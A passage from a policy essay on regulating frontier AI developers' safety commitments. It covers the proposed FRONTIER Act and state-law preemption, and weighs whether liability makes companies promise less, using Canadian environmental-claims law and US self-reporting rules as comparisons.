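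Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December 2026. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July that would require audits and transparency reports, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its original version would also have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

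On 19 November, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stricter rules. The full text was not yet public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would also require audits and disclosures when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves the revised bill's prospects, but President Trump opposes new AI legislation and could veto it.

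The administration has also challenged state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to contest them in court. In July 2026, the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act would have left generally applicable laws in place, so lawsuits over deceptive claims could probably have continued even if it had displaced state audit rules.

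### Whether liability makes companies promise less

The main objection to all these penalties is that a company can avoid them by promising less. It could declare Level 1 instead of Level 3, replace "we will delay release" with "we aim to manage release responsibly", or stop publishing anything it does not have to. Customers would know less than they would under a scheme without penalties.

Companies have done something similar with climate goals. South Pole, a climate consultancy, surveyed about 1,200 companies in 2022 and found that roughly a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them. But companies may keep quiet for many reasons, including fear of criticism from campaigners or politicians, and may still be working towards their targets.

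In June 2024, the Canadian parliament amended the law to require companies to support environmental claims about their business with proper evidence, or risk a penalty of up to 3% of their global revenue. The Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands companies, promptly removed the content from its website and social media accounts, and blamed uncertainty about the new law. In 2025, the Royal Bank of Canada abandoned a C$500 billion target for sustainable finance. It said it might not have measured some of the activity properly, and it cited the same law when it declined to publish other figures.

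Liability clearly affected what these organisations were willing to say, but the public may not have lost by it. If the bank's figures were unreliable, customers were better off without them. But the Pathways Alliance may have removed accurate claims along with doubtful ones, and outsiders could no longer examine either. In November 2025, the Canadian government proposed to repeal parts of the law, arguing that it had led some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts.

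The downgrades of European investment funds also followed stricter rules and probably made the funds' categories more accurate. Neither case had a comparison group, so nobody can say how many of the withdrawn claims were true. Losing true claims would be worse for an AI scheme than losing false ones, and the scheme's designers have some control over which ones it loses.

#### A required minimum

A legislature can limit how far companies retreat from their commitments by requiring every large developer to meet at least Level 1. A company could still choose not to declare Level 3, but it would have to test its models even if it declared nothing. The EU takes roughly this approach, since its basic duties apply even to companies that refuse to sign the Code.

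A required minimum would make any of the 490 lax developers in the earlier audit example that had not been testing their models start doing so. It does little to encourage anyone to go further, so customers or government buyers would still need to reward higher levels. Legislators would also have to define the minimum precisely, because if they required only a "reasonable" framework, companies would again decide what that meant.

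#### Protection for honest corrections

A careful company may avoid a precise claim because it fears a penalty for an innocent mistake. For example, a 5% chance of a $40 million penalty would outweigh $1 million of extra profit from declaring Level 2. If the company can correct innocent mistakes without a penalty, it is better off declaring.

Other laws already reduce penalties for companies that report their own violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days, generally corrects it within 60 days, and meets some other conditions. The agency can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rules. Under the False Claims Act, a company that reports its false claim within 30 days of learning about it and cooperates fully may owe double damages instead of triple.

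The protection should end once an investigation begins, or companies would wait to see whether anyone noticed. It should also not cover the same mistake indefinitely, because a company that reports finding an unprotected copy of its model weights every year is no longer making an innocent mistake.

#### Penalties only for false statements

A scheme could instead punish companies for lying but not for missing a goal. A company would be punished for saying it met all 50 security requirements when it knew it met only 39. It would not be punished for sincerely saying that it intended to meet all 50 by June, even if it missed that date. Anthropic's roadmap goals already work somewhat like this.

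This would encourage companies to set ambitious goals and publish their failures. But it suits Level 2 better than Level 3, whose main promise is about a future decision. If a company could cancel that promise the day before a launch, customers could not rely on it, even though the company had never lied.

A notice period would help. A company could leave Level 3, but only for models it begins training after announcing the change. The developer that missed its standard in August would then have to delay that model or accept the penalty for breaking its commitment, but it could promise less for the next one. This would still discourage some companies from declaring Level 3, particularly those that expect to miss the standard often. Customers would learn something from their absence, provided that the companies that do declare Level 3 face a real chance of an audit.
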